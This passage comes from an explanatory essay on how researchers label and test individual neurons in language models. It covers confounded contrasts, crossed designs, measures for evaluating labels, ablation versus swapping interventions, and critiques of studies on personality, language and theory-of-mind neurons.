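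*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but rejects the third, the possibility of error. It also prefers an account of representation that does not vary with the task. This may well be better as a general theory of representation. But the possibility of error is worth keeping when naming neurons, because a label that no response could contradict is only shorthand for the contrast used to find the neuron.

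### Labels as predictions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a more practical line. No explanation of a network is correct for every purpose, and a good one lets people predict and control what the network does. Researchers should therefore state which questions the explanation has to answer, which explanations they would consider, and how they measure error. Once they have fixed these, which explanation is best is a matter of fact. It is the one with the lowest average error,

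L(e) = average over all questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. For neuron P, the questions could be whether it is active on each kind of text. On lies in novels and honest letters, the labels "deception" and "fiction" are both always right. On all four kinds of text, "deception" is wrong half the time and "fiction" never is.

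A problem is non-identifiable when incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. Underspecification mainly affects methods that only observe the network, such as probes, because many explanations fit the same observations. Overdetermination mainly affects methods that intervene on the network, because several parts of it may each be sufficient for the same behaviour.

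The paper gives a minimal example of overdetermination. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, U and V, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If the experimenter sets V to 0, the network still works, so U alone seems to explain it. V alone explains it equally well. Choosing the smaller explanation doesn't help, because they are the same size. But if the experimenter sets U to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, whereas it would stay 0 if V alone were the explanation. The same test on V rules out U alone, which leaves only the explanation that includes both.

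More varied interventions are therefore the main remedy for overdetermination. For underspecification, the paper recommends considering fewer explanations, such as only simple ones. With labels, new kinds of text can also reduce the number of explanations, as they did for P. Leaving out awkward questions never helps, because it can only increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly.

Non-identifiability is one of four failure modes that the paper describes. All of them can affect a "deception neuron":

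| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample, the random seed or the settings | New texts put different neurons at the top |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation under consideration fits badly | The neuron responds to several unrelated things, so no single word fits |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Deception" and "fiction" both fit |
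| Mismatch of measure and claim | The quantity measured is not the one the claim is about | A difference between two sets of texts serves as evidence that the model uses the category |

The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of the four. For concept neurons, the mismatch is probably more common, since it arises whenever someone names a neuron after a contrast. More texts will reduce the estimation error but not the mismatch. According to the paper, comparisons such as those with random networks deal with much of the mismatch. They do expose labels that don't depend on training, but a trained network could contain far more information about deception than any random one without ever using it.

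Judging labels by their predictions also has a limit, because a label may predict well only on some texts. A neuron might reliably detect fraudulent emails but respond to something else in other texts. "Fraud neuron" would then be a good label for a company that filters email, but a false description of how the model divides up texts. People who believe that a network runs one true algorithm don't have to accept this practical view of explanation. But they still need evidence that singles out that algorithm, as the paper points out, so they face the problem of identifiability too.

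### Concepts without a human name

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt that the right label has to be a human word. They assume that people and machines form different concepts. If so, some machine concepts have no human counterpart, and even those that seem to have one would differ from it on closer inspection. They suggest the name sentiment_M for the concept behind Radford and colleagues' sentiment neuron. The M stands for machine, as a reminder that the concept only partly overlaps with what people mean by sentiment.

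Chess provides good evidence that a concept can be useful, and that people can learn it, before anyone has a word for it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The study kept the concepts that another program could learn and that seemed new when compared with human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied examples of these concepts, and all four performed better afterwards. But language models learn from human writing, so they may share more of people's categories than AlphaZero does.

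The evidence from language models is thinner. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word that makes Gemma-3-4B-IT answer in a single sentence, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, it included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from a median of 37 to 4. They conclude that "lack" is a synonym for brevity among machines but not among people. However, people asked for a lack answer might well keep it short too.

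The same experiments give some support to the opposing view, that existing words are enough if one uses many of them. Across seven concepts, the new words produced on average 92% of the intended change in Gemma's answers. The longer plain-English descriptions that Gemma wrote of the new words produced 83%, and the first synonym it gave produced only 25%. But all seven were already human concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, so it is unsurprising that English could describe them.

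Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also tried to learn a concept from the model. They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to answers meant to be extremely "good" in this sense, and 3.2 to those meant to be extremely "not good". The effect is modest, but the model sorted the examples itself, whereas a person sorts them in an ordinary contrast.

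That difference matters when the model has a category that nobody has thought to sort texts by. Suppose the category were statements that the speaker has a reason to distort, which would include advertising, flattery and many lies. Researchers who contrasted deceptive texts with honest ones would find the neurons for this category and label them deception neurons.

### Three requirements

The standards define a concept differently but require much the same evidence. There is good reason to call a category the model's own if it meets three requirements, and an experiment could show that it fails any one of them.

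1. **The response follows the concept and not its rivals.** The neuron should be active on deception in all kinds of text, including kinds that the original contrast lacked. It should stay quiet on fiction, sarcasm or an instruction to lie when nobody is deceiving anyone. The label fails if a rival label predicts the activations better.
2. **The model uses the concept.** Changing the activation should change how the model handles deception and leave most other behaviour alone. A neuron whose removal has no effect may still have a backup, like U and V, so the experimenter also has to test neurons in groups and to raise activations as well as remove them.
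3. **The category matches groupings found without the label.** If researchers group neurons or texts by what happens inside the model, with no human labels, one of the groups should correspond roughly to deception. The label fails if deceptive texts are scattered over many groups, or if they share one with advertising and flattery.

An experimenter who never thought to test flattery could find that the neurons for distorted statements meet the first two requirements when labelled "deception". Only the third requirement doesn't depend on someone having thought of the right rival category.

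## Testing what the neurons respond to

If most of the deceptive texts are conversations and most of the honest ones are not, the label "dialogue" fits the contrast about as well as "deception". To decide between the two labels, the experimenter needs honest conversations and deceptive monologues.

### A crossed design

Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of text. Suppose that one neuron has these mean activations:

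| | Dialogue | Monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Honest | 2.8 | 0.2 |

If 90% of the deceptive texts and 10% of the honest ones are dialogue, the averages are

- deceptive: 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 2.74
- honest: 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.46

"Dialogue" is clearly a better name for the neuron than "deception". The contrast of 2.28 makes the neuron look like a good candidate for deception, but if half of each set is dialogue, the averages become 1.7 and 1.5, so deception accounts for only 0.2. Comparing dialogue with monologue in the same balanced texts gives 2.9 against 0.3, a difference of 2.6.

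Because deception adds 0.2 in both columns, the unbalanced contrast splits neatly into two parts:

contrast = effect of deception + (difference in the share of dialogue) × effect of dialogue = 0.2 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 2.28.

The formula also implies that the two sets of texts must be closely balanced. If their shares of dialogue differ by just eight percentage points, dialogue contributes as much to the contrast as deception does.

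Collecting more texts from the same sources would not reveal the mistake, because 90% of the deceptive texts would still be dialogue. The crossed design doesn't prove that the neuron ignores deception either, because it can miss a small effect. If activations within each kind of text have a standard deviation of 1, an effect of 0.2 is twice its standard error only with about 100 texts of each kind. Such an effect may be real but still far too small to justify calling this a deception neuron.

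Nordfors crossed more properties in the same way, combining the tipping point and other abstract patterns with topics and languages. Translating a text into Chinese, Spanish, Russian or French activated a pattern's neurons about as much as another English text did, and a Japanese translation activated them slightly less. Nordfors also silenced the neurons for the tipping point and asked the model to name the pattern and the subject of a text about a collapsing ecosystem. The model named a different pattern but still gave the subject as ecology. When Nordfors silenced the ecology neurons instead, the model described the pattern correctly but gave the subject as biophysics.

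This is the right design, but the demonstration is weaker than it looks. The published cases are ones where silencing worked, and only one of the four patterns has cases in languages other than English. Each set also contains at least 40,000 neurons, about 4% of the model's total. With the tipping-point neurons silenced, the model labelled the subject of the ecosystem text "Ecological Nonsense" and wrote that the text's terminology doesn't exist in real ecology, so the silencing seems to have affected more than a single abstract pattern.

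### Old labels on new texts

A simpler test is to try the label on texts from another source. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with BERT and found units that seemed to respond to one thing on Quora and another on Wikipedia. To check that they weren't imagining the patterns, they had annotators read ten sentences at a time without knowing whether these were a unit's top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of the random sets. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they depended on the corpus as well as the unit.

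Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences in its embedding space. Each of their four corpora occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its embedding. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. A unit's top ten sentences come from one edge of the region, so they often resemble one another even if the unit doesn't represent what they have in common.

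They also looked for links between units and individual words. For each unit, they sorted the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one band to the next. In any one corpus, 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora. That is still more than the 0.5% expected if the trends in different corpora were unrelated, so some units do respond to something general.

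The equivalent test for a contrast is to score each neuron separately in several corpora and keep those that score well in all of them. The raw activations should also be put on a common scale. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a unit's top ten activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. The top sentences from one corpus may therefore produce activations that would be unremarkable in another.

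Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so a neuron that responds to a particular phrase should stop responding. The experimenter has to paraphrase both sets, because otherwise the style of the rewriting becomes a new difference between them. Translation removes nearly all the shared words, though names and numbers may remain. If a neuron stops responding after translation, the result is harder to interpret. A neuron that responds to deception in English but not in Korean might be responding to English words, or the model might handle deception separately in the two languages. In either case, the experimenter has to narrow the label.

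The most direct way to test whether a neuron responds to a keyword or to the concept is to use texts that contain one without the other. A deception neuron should respond to a man saying that the cheque is in the post when he hasn't written it, even though he uses no word for deception. It should not respond to a dictionary entry for "lie", which contains the word but isn't deceptive. Wilam's prompts with the Python word "for" in comments and strings similarly test the keyword without the concept. Wilam has not yet compared the generated prompts with real code, which would be the equivalent of trying a new corpus.

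### False alarms and misses

If a neuron's label is right, the neuron should fire on texts that fit the label and not on others. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested both predictions on labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The study randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in an earlier evaluation, which put them in the top 0.6% by score.

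To test the first prediction, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. To test the second, they searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each fitted the label. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted its label, and the label covered 50% of the phrases on which the neuron fired. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

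The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing. A neuron that responds strongly to weekdays and very weakly to many other words would score badly, even though the label describes most of its output. But the labels also failed on words that plainly fitted them, which the earlier evaluation had missed.

That evaluation used GPT-4 to predict a neuron's activations from its label and measured how well the predictions correlated with the real ones. It used only ten texts for each neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on "2000" but is labelled "2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the five random texts will include it only about 0.5% of the time, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score even though half of what it predicts is wrong.

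Vague labels are harder to refute. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to". A label like "pizza and related food items" may or may not include pasta. One-word labels like "deception" have the same problem. An experimenter should decide before the test whether bluffing at poker, for instance, counts as deception.

Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' activations between prompts to test whether the output changed as the labels implied. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen because they were more active on the relevant words than on other words had far more effect. This is encouraging for choosing neurons by contrast, which works in much the same way, although the effects required swapping hundreds of neurons.

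Labels look more accurate than they are when the only test is whether a neuron fires on inputs that match its label. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), a study of an image classifier, counts a label as confirmed if the neuron fires on at least 80% of new images of the concept. Half of the 64 labels passed. One neuron labelled "snowy mountain" fired on 95% of new images of snowy mountains, but also on 53% of other images, so where snowy mountains are rare, most of the images it fires on would show something else.

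A good measure has to penalise both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, illustrates this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on pets. In the table, "overlap" is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

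| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the overlap singles out the correct label, "pet". "Animal" also gets a perfect score on the first share, and "dog" and "cat" get perfect scores on the second.

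Oikarinen and colleagues used this idea to build two tests of the measures themselves. One removes the label from a random half of the inputs that have it, which makes the label too narrow. The other doubles the number of labelled inputs by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A measure passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in each test, both for real neurons and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly. Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap and one version of average precision passed.

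The difference in means, the simplest score for a contrast, was not among them. It nearly always fell when labels were added, but it fell for only 60% of real neurons when labels were missing. The problem arises when a concept is rare. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on ten texts that have the concept and 0 on 9,990 that don't. Losing half the labels moves five active texts into the negative set, where they hardly affect the average, so the difference drops only from 1 to 0.9995, while the correlation between label and activation drops from 1 to 0.71. With ten texts in each set, the difference in means would fall to 0.67, so this problem matters less in a balanced contrast than in a test on ordinary text, where deception may be rare.

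The version of average precision that passed uses the label to predict whether the neuron is active. Suau and colleagues' version, which uses the activations to predict the label, was borderline. It passed on real neurons but failed on simulated ones when the data were perfectly balanced. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons whose correct labels they knew, such as those representing the classes in an image classifier's final layer. On a scale where 1 means that every correct pairing of neuron and label outranks every wrong one, correlation scored 0.88, the difference in means 0.70 and Suau and colleagues' version of average precision 0.69. It therefore makes sense to find neurons with a contrast and then check their labels by correlation on a broader sample.

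### What has changed since the older studies

The error rates from these studies don't carry over to current models. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the output coordinates of BERT, a 2018 model, and Huang and colleagues examined labels for a 2019 model. Many newer studies examine MLP neurons, which are more likely to have individual meanings, in larger models. Current models also handle many languages, so translation is a practical test, and they can write paraphrases and crossed sets of texts in minutes.

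The earlier GPT-4 labels were based largely on the texts that activated a neuron most, but those texts can share a feature unrelated to why the neuron fired. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat" because cats often sit in them. Its method pairs each image that strongly activates a neuron with the most similar image on which the neuron's activation is below average. A labelling model then describes what the first images have and the second ones lack. The label "cat" no longer fits if the second set includes cats without cartons.

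The same search would work on texts, and could find rival explanations that the experimenter hadn't thought of. For each deceptive text that activates the neuron, the experimenter would look for a similar text that doesn't. If the texts that don't activate it are equally deceptive but lack the dialogue found in those that do, the label is wrong. However, the search relies on a second model to measure similarity, so it may miss differences that affect only the model under study.

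Wilam also includes the limits of a label in the result. Two of the nine checks in Wilam's method, the null tests, can stop an analysis, and the other seven restrict what the experimenter may claim. For instance, if adding code to a prompt changes the response to a Python element, the experimenter may not compare that element across prompts of different lengths.

### Different ranges of one unit

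So far, we have assumed that a higher activation means more of the concept. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, suggest that a unit can represent several concepts, each in its own range of activations. The units they studied are hidden-state dimensions, rather than MLP neurons, in models including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B.

In GPT-2, they listed the top 30% of units for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones. The two lists shared more than 60% of their units, whereas random lists would share 30%. They take this as a sign of polysemanticity, but they ranked the units by activation size, which by itself makes lists overlap.

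Their main finding is that a unit's activations for any one category roughly follow a bell curve, and that the curves for different categories have different centres. In Llama-3.2-3B, one unit's middle range of activations for technology news contained stories about microchips. Stories near the top of that range mixed technology with business, and stories near the bottom touched on subjects like marathon running.

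Haider and colleagues tested the ranges by silencing units only when their activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target category. On four categories of news, this lowered GPT-2's accuracy on the target by 85 percentage points, compared with 87 when they silenced the same units completely. The average loss on the other categories was 6 points instead of 16 in GPT-2, and 48 instead of 66 in Llama-3.2-3B. Limiting the silencing to these ranges therefore helps, but the ranges still overlap considerably. If two categories have equal spreads, ranges this wide overlap unless the averages are at least five standard deviations apart.

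A simpler possible explanation for the results is that a unit represents only one property, such as how technical the wording is. Sports, business and technology news would then each have a typical activation level because their wording differs. To test whether the unit represents this one property or several concepts, an experimenter could vary how technical the wording is within each category. If the activation follows the wording, the activation ranges for the categories reflect different degrees of that property.

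A score computed from two sets of texts can be misleading. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0 on honest texts, 2 on deceptive ones and 4 on openly fictional ones. Contrasting deceptive with honest texts would easily find this neuron, but someone who then used it as a lie detector would see the strongest activations on novels. To avoid this, researchers can look at the activations for each kind of text before reducing them to a score.

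### A test case: neurons for personality traits

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Yuto Harada and Hiro Taiyo Hamada looked for neurons for the Big Five, the traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. They used the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire, twelve for each trait. They gave each statement to a model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and prompted it to act as a classifier and answer with one of five trait names, which the prompt listed both before and after the statement. They recorded the activations at the prompt's final token. For each trait, they compared its twelve statements with the other 48 and ranked the neurons by average precision.

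Half of the questionnaire's statements describe the low end of a trait. For example, being quiet and being sociable both count under extraversion. A neuron with a perfect score for extraversion would fire on both, so at most it responds to statements about how extraverted someone is, not specifically to descriptions of extraverted people.

It might also be helping to produce the answer, which is the same as the trait whenever the model classifies a statement correctly. A third possibility is the vocabulary, since statements about one trait tend to use related words. Three further tests would distinguish these explanations:

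| Test | Neuron for the trait | Neuron for the answer | Neuron for certain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a letter instead of a name, and change which letter stands for which trait | Follows the trait | Follows the letter | Follows the words |
| Put the statement first, and read activations there | Active | Silent | Active |
| Use short stories that show the trait without the questionnaire's words | Active | Active | Silent |

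The second test is not conclusive by itself, because a neuron that represents the trait may activate only at the end of a prompt. The first test avoids this problem by measuring every activation at the same position.

The published results give only indirect evidence of what the neurons respond to. A probe on the residual stream could distinguish the traits well starting about a fifth of the way through the model. The 1,000 most selective neurons for each trait were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19, out of 32. A model has probably not computed its answer by layer 6, so the earlier neurons may well respond to the statement. They could be responding to the trait or to its vocabulary. The later neurons could be helping to produce the answer.

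The probe's accuracy may also be inflated. Harada and Hamada tested it on one statement at a time after training it on the other 59. The questionnaire divides the traits into 15 narrower facets of four statements each, so the training set always included the three other statements on the same facet as the one being tested. Leaving out a whole facet would have better tested whether the probe had learned the trait.

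Neurons for agreeableness were already common in the earliest layers. Harada and Hamada suggest that this is because instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, rewards cooperative behaviour. All their models had been instruction-tuned, and comparing them with the same models before tuning would test this explanation. Alternatively, statements about agreeableness may just be easier to recognise by their words.

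Harada and Hamada also asked whether related traits share neurons. In people, agreeableness tends to go with conscientiousness and emotional stability, and extraversion with open-mindedness. The neurons did not follow this pattern. Agreeableness and conscientiousness shared relatively few neurons, while extraversion shared more with several other traits. As Harada and Hamada recognise, this isn't surprising, because the human correlations describe which people score high on both traits. A model can encode the fact that agreeable people are often conscientious and still represent statements about the two traits separately.

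For every pair of traits, the top 10% of neurons overlapped far less than random lists would. Harada and Hamada read this as a sign that the model keeps the traits largely separate, but they caution that they looked for neurons that distinguish one trait from all the others, not neurons that respond to two traits together. The method also produces low overlap even from noise. If statements about agreeableness fill the top places in a neuron's ranking, fewer places are left for statements about conscientiousness. With five equal groups and random activations, a neuron's differences in means for two traits correlate at −0.25. If these differences follow a bell curve, the top 10% lists overlap only about 40% as much as random lists. Average precision should behave similarly. Shuffling the trait labels would give the exact overlap expected from noise, and only an overlap below that would be evidence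 that the model separates the traits.

Finally, Harada and Hamada changed the neurons' activations. They took the top 30% of neurons for a target trait and set each to the 99th percentile of its values on that trait's statements. They also set the neurons for the statement's own trait to the 1st percentile of their values on other statements. In layer 16, where the probe was most accurate, the probe then switched to the target trait more than 80% of the time for some traits, and it seldom switched to any other trait. When they only lowered the neurons for the statement's own trait, the probe's answers mostly scattered over the remaining traits.

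The trait names that the model generated were harder to control. Even when Harada and Hamada changed the top 30% of neurons across the whole model, well over 100,000 neurons, the model gave the target name in at most about half of cases. Extraversion was the easiest to produce, and the model often answered "Extraversion" when they aimed for agreeableness or negative emotionality. Changing neurons only in layer 16 had almost no effect on the answer.

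The success with the probe is less impressive than it sounds, because setting thousands of neurons in layer 16 to values typical of extraversion is almost bound to make the probe output extraversion. Those neurons add their output directly to the residual stream that the probe reads, and Harada and Hamada selected them for separating the same 60 statements they had used to train the probe. The model's own answer also depends on the unchanged neurons, the attention blocks and all the later layers. If the neurons in layer 16 were mainly responsible for choosing the answer, changing them should have affected it more. That counts against the simplest version of the answer explanation for that layer, but it doesn't show that the neurons represent personality.

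Harada and Hamada think the unwanted "Extraversion" answers may come from neurons that extraversion shares with other traits. Alternatively, the model may tend to answer "Extraversion" when that many of its neurons are disturbed. Harada and Hamada report no control with random neurons. Setting the same number of random neurons to similarly extreme values would show how often the model answers "Extraversion" when the neurons weren't chosen for any trait.

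## Testing whether the model uses the neurons

In Harada and Hamada's experiment, changing the neurons in one layer switched a probe's output but hardly affected the model's own answer. The probe detected information that was not needed for the model's answer, or that was also available from elsewhere.

### Encoded and used information

A probe learns its own weights, so it can pick up any information that the activations contain. The model's later layers have fixed weights, which may not let that information affect the output. The second pitfall that Antverg and Belinkov describe is mistaking information the model encodes for information it uses. They tested their three rankings again, this time without a probe. They changed the top-ranked units of multilingual BERT on English, Spanish and French sentences and checked which words the model then predicted. Changing the units for tense should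 turn "makes" into "made". If the model predicts "make" or "prepared" instead, the change has affected something other than tense. Antverg and Belinkov therefore counted the errors in which the model predicted another form of the same word with a different value of the attribute.

Setting units to zero achieved very little. In layer 2, Antverg and Belinkov could usually zero about 400 of the 768 units without affecting the output. When they zeroed 600 or more, the model mostly predicted punctuation. They hid none of the words, so the model only had to reproduce a word in its input, which may have made the task too easy to disrupt.

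They had more success with shifting the units. For a word with the value z (masculine, for instance), they moved each chosen unit in the direction of the other value, z′:

new a_j = a_j + α_j (q_j(z′) − q_j(z)),

where q_j is the unit's average for a value, as before, and α_j falls from 8 for the top-ranked unit to 0 for the lowest. Shifting the 50 top Probeless units for Spanish gender in layer 2 made 49% of the predictions wrong, and 37% were errors of the right kind. Zeroing the same 50 units gave 1% and 0%.

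The Gaussian ranking, which had been the best for probes with few units, did worse here. For grammatical number in Spanish, in the last layer, errors of the right kind levelled off at 40% with 80 Probeless units, 23% with 150 Linear units and 16% with 140 Gaussian units. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same. However, the test favours Probeless, because it shifts each unit by an amount that depends on the difference between two averages, and Probeless ranks units by that same difference. Linear's lists are usually more similar to Probeless's than the Gaussian lists are, so Linear may benefit too. The experiment shows that a few dozen units can control a grammatical attribute, but it doesn't show which ranking best finds the units the model uses.

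### Ways to change an activation

Suppose a neuron's average activation is 8.5 on deceptive texts and 7.5 on honest ones. The table shows how five interventions change its activation on a typical deceptive text.

| Intervention | New activation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | 0 | −8.5 |
| Set it to its mean over both sets | 8.0 | −0.5 |
| Swap in its value from a typical honest text | 7.5 | −1.0 |
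| Shift it by 8 times the difference between the sets | 0.5 | −8.0 |
| Boost it to its highest value on deceptive texts (say 10) | 10 | +1.5 |

Only 1.0 of the 8.5 relates to deception. The rest is a constant that the neuron supplies on every text, and the later layers learned their weights with that constant in place. If the model fails after zeroing, the cause may be the loss of the information about deception or just the loss of the constant. Hanna and colleagues warn against zeroing because activations are seldom zero, so it can put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Shifting by a large multiple carries the same risk.

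Setting a neuron to zero may not even switch it off. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) gave three small models unfinished factual sentences in Indonesian. They measured how often changing the neurons for another language made the answer in that language more likely, relative to the Indonesian answer. Zeroing the English neurons made the English answer relatively more likely in 84% to 100% of cases, the opposite of what switching them off should do. Setting the same neurons to the 10th percentile of their activations did so in only 5% to 34%. The nonlinear functions in these models allow slightly negative outputs, so many of the neurons were probably below zero on Indonesian text, and zeroing raised them.

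Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean removes only the variation and keeps the constant part. But the mean may be a value the neuron never outputs. For example, if a neuron outputs 10 on one text in ten and 0 on the others, its mean is 1.

Swapping uses a value that the neuron really takes, and it allows a more precise prediction. If the experimenter gives the neurons for grammatical number their values from "the key on the cabinet", a model reading "the keys on the cabinet" should continue with "is" instead of "are". A word other than these two would suggest that the swap had damaged the model's processing. However, every text must be paired with a closely matched one, and the result concerns only what differs between the two. Swapping only some neurons also produces a combination of values that no real text would, although each value is realistic.

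Boosting a neuron tests whether more activation leads to more of the behaviour. If it does, the neuron can influence the output, but the model may not normally rely on it. For example, a neuron that raises the probability of the word "lie" could make a model talk about lying without helping it recognise lies.

Removing neurons shows at most that the model needs them. Hanna and colleagues also want to know whether the chosen parts are sufficient, so they keep those parts and swap the activations everywhere else. They measure the result as

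F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅),

where m is the intact model's score, m_∅ its score with everything swapped, and m_C its score with only the chosen parts kept. If these are 0.8, −0.6 and 0.66, then F is 0.9, so the chosen parts account for 90% of the performance. Hanna and colleagues apply this to whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but it would work for neurons too. A list of deception neurons could easily fail the test even if removing it did great harm, because recognising a lie also requires reading the sentence.

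### Control sets and double dissociation

Removing any large group of neurons can damage the model, so the experimenter needs to remove a control set of the same size and compare the effects. Most studies use random neurons as the control. For example, *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that ablating its "key" neurons changed the part-of-speech tag for 46.3% of verbs, while ablating random neurons changed it for 4.5%.

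Random sets rarely include unusual neurons. Llama-3-8B has 131,072 residual-stream units across the outputs of all its layers. Suppose 100 of these have such large activations that zeroing any one of them cripples the model. A random 0.125% of the units (164) would miss all 100 about 88% of the time. If a contrast tends to pick such units, zeroing the units it lists will harm the model far more than zeroing a random set, whatever the contrast was about.

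Low-scoring neurons are another option, but "low" is ambiguous. Neurons with t closest to zero respond about equally to both sets of texts. Those with the most negative t respond more to the negative set, so they can be just as selective as the top-scoring neurons.

A stricter control compares each chosen neuron with another from the same layer whose activations have a similar average and spread but whose t is near zero. If disabling the chosen neurons still does more harm, large activations can't be the reason.

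The experimenter also checks which tasks the model gets worse at. Suppose that removing the neurons from a grammar contrast lowers the score on a grammar test by 30 points and the score on an arithmetic test by 2. The grammar test might simply be more sensitive to any damage. To rule this out, the experimenter looks for a second set of neurons whose removal harms arithmetic and spares grammar. This pattern is called a double dissociation, and it can't be explained by one test being more fragile in general. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of pattern for 46 tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain as the removed neurons and 2.5% on the others.

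### Localisers for language and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues' study of language units is the best-known use of ablation to support a localiser. In ten models, zeroing just 0.125% of the units greatly lowered scores on three collections of language tests (a Cohen's d of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units). With 1% of the units zeroed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", whereas it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were zeroed.

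When tested on new material, the units also responded most strongly to sentences and most weakly to non-words, as the brain's language areas do, and they responded more to natural language than to equations or computer code. This is good evidence that they track something general about language. The ablation is harder to interpret because a model that has broken down for any reason may produce gibberish.

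Hanna and colleagues make this objection in more detail. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and storing their values less precisely can be enough to ruin a model's performance. A method that looks for differences in activation is likely to pick these units, and zeroing them would severely damage the model's performance. The drop in language test scores might therefore come from removing these outlying units rather than a language network.

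The objection is weaker because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by Welch's t, which, unlike the raw difference in means, doesn't favour a unit just for having large activations. But an outlying unit can still get a high t if it differs consistently between sentences and non-words, and three random sets per model are unlikely to reveal how much harm ablating such units does. Repeating the ablation with swapped values and a control set matched for activation size would probably show whether the objection is right.

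AlKhamissi and colleagues had less success with other abilities. They looked for theory-of-mind units by contrasting ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs. They looked for mathematics units by contrasting hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. Removing the units had the expected effect in only four of ten models for theory of mind and three of ten for mathematics.

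Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) extended these tests to 11 language models and five models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters, in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They used the same two contrasts and zeroed the top 1% of units, the bottom 1%, or a random 1%, drawing the random set 15 times for each model. On three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three involving mathematics, removing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing the control units. On one mathematics benchmark, MATH, removing the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the top or random units.

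The worst result for the localisers came from comparing them with each other. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units from the mathematics contrast hurt performance more than removing the units from the theory-of-mind contrast. If the localisers had worked as intended, removing the theory-of-mind units would have hurt more.

Some of this may be due to the design. Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least activated, but they chose the units with the lowest t, which include those that respond most strongly to the negative texts. For mathematics, the negative texts are easy sums, so it is not surprising that removing these units harmed mathematics. The ranking from the stories is also noisy because it compares only ten stories with ten others, whereas the mathematics contrast had 100 problems on each side. The mathematics problems were also very uniform.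 They all add or subtract two numbers, between 100 and 200 for the hard problems and between 1 and 20 for the easy ones. This uniformity inflates t, so the mathematics list may well have included units that matter for almost everything. Finally, the models had to answer with a letter, so a damaged model might have failed only because it could not give its answer in that form.

Even so, the study undermines the usual inference that units found by a contrast serve the function it targets. It shows that a localiser that works in people can select units in a model that are no more important for the task than others, though it did not test the language units.

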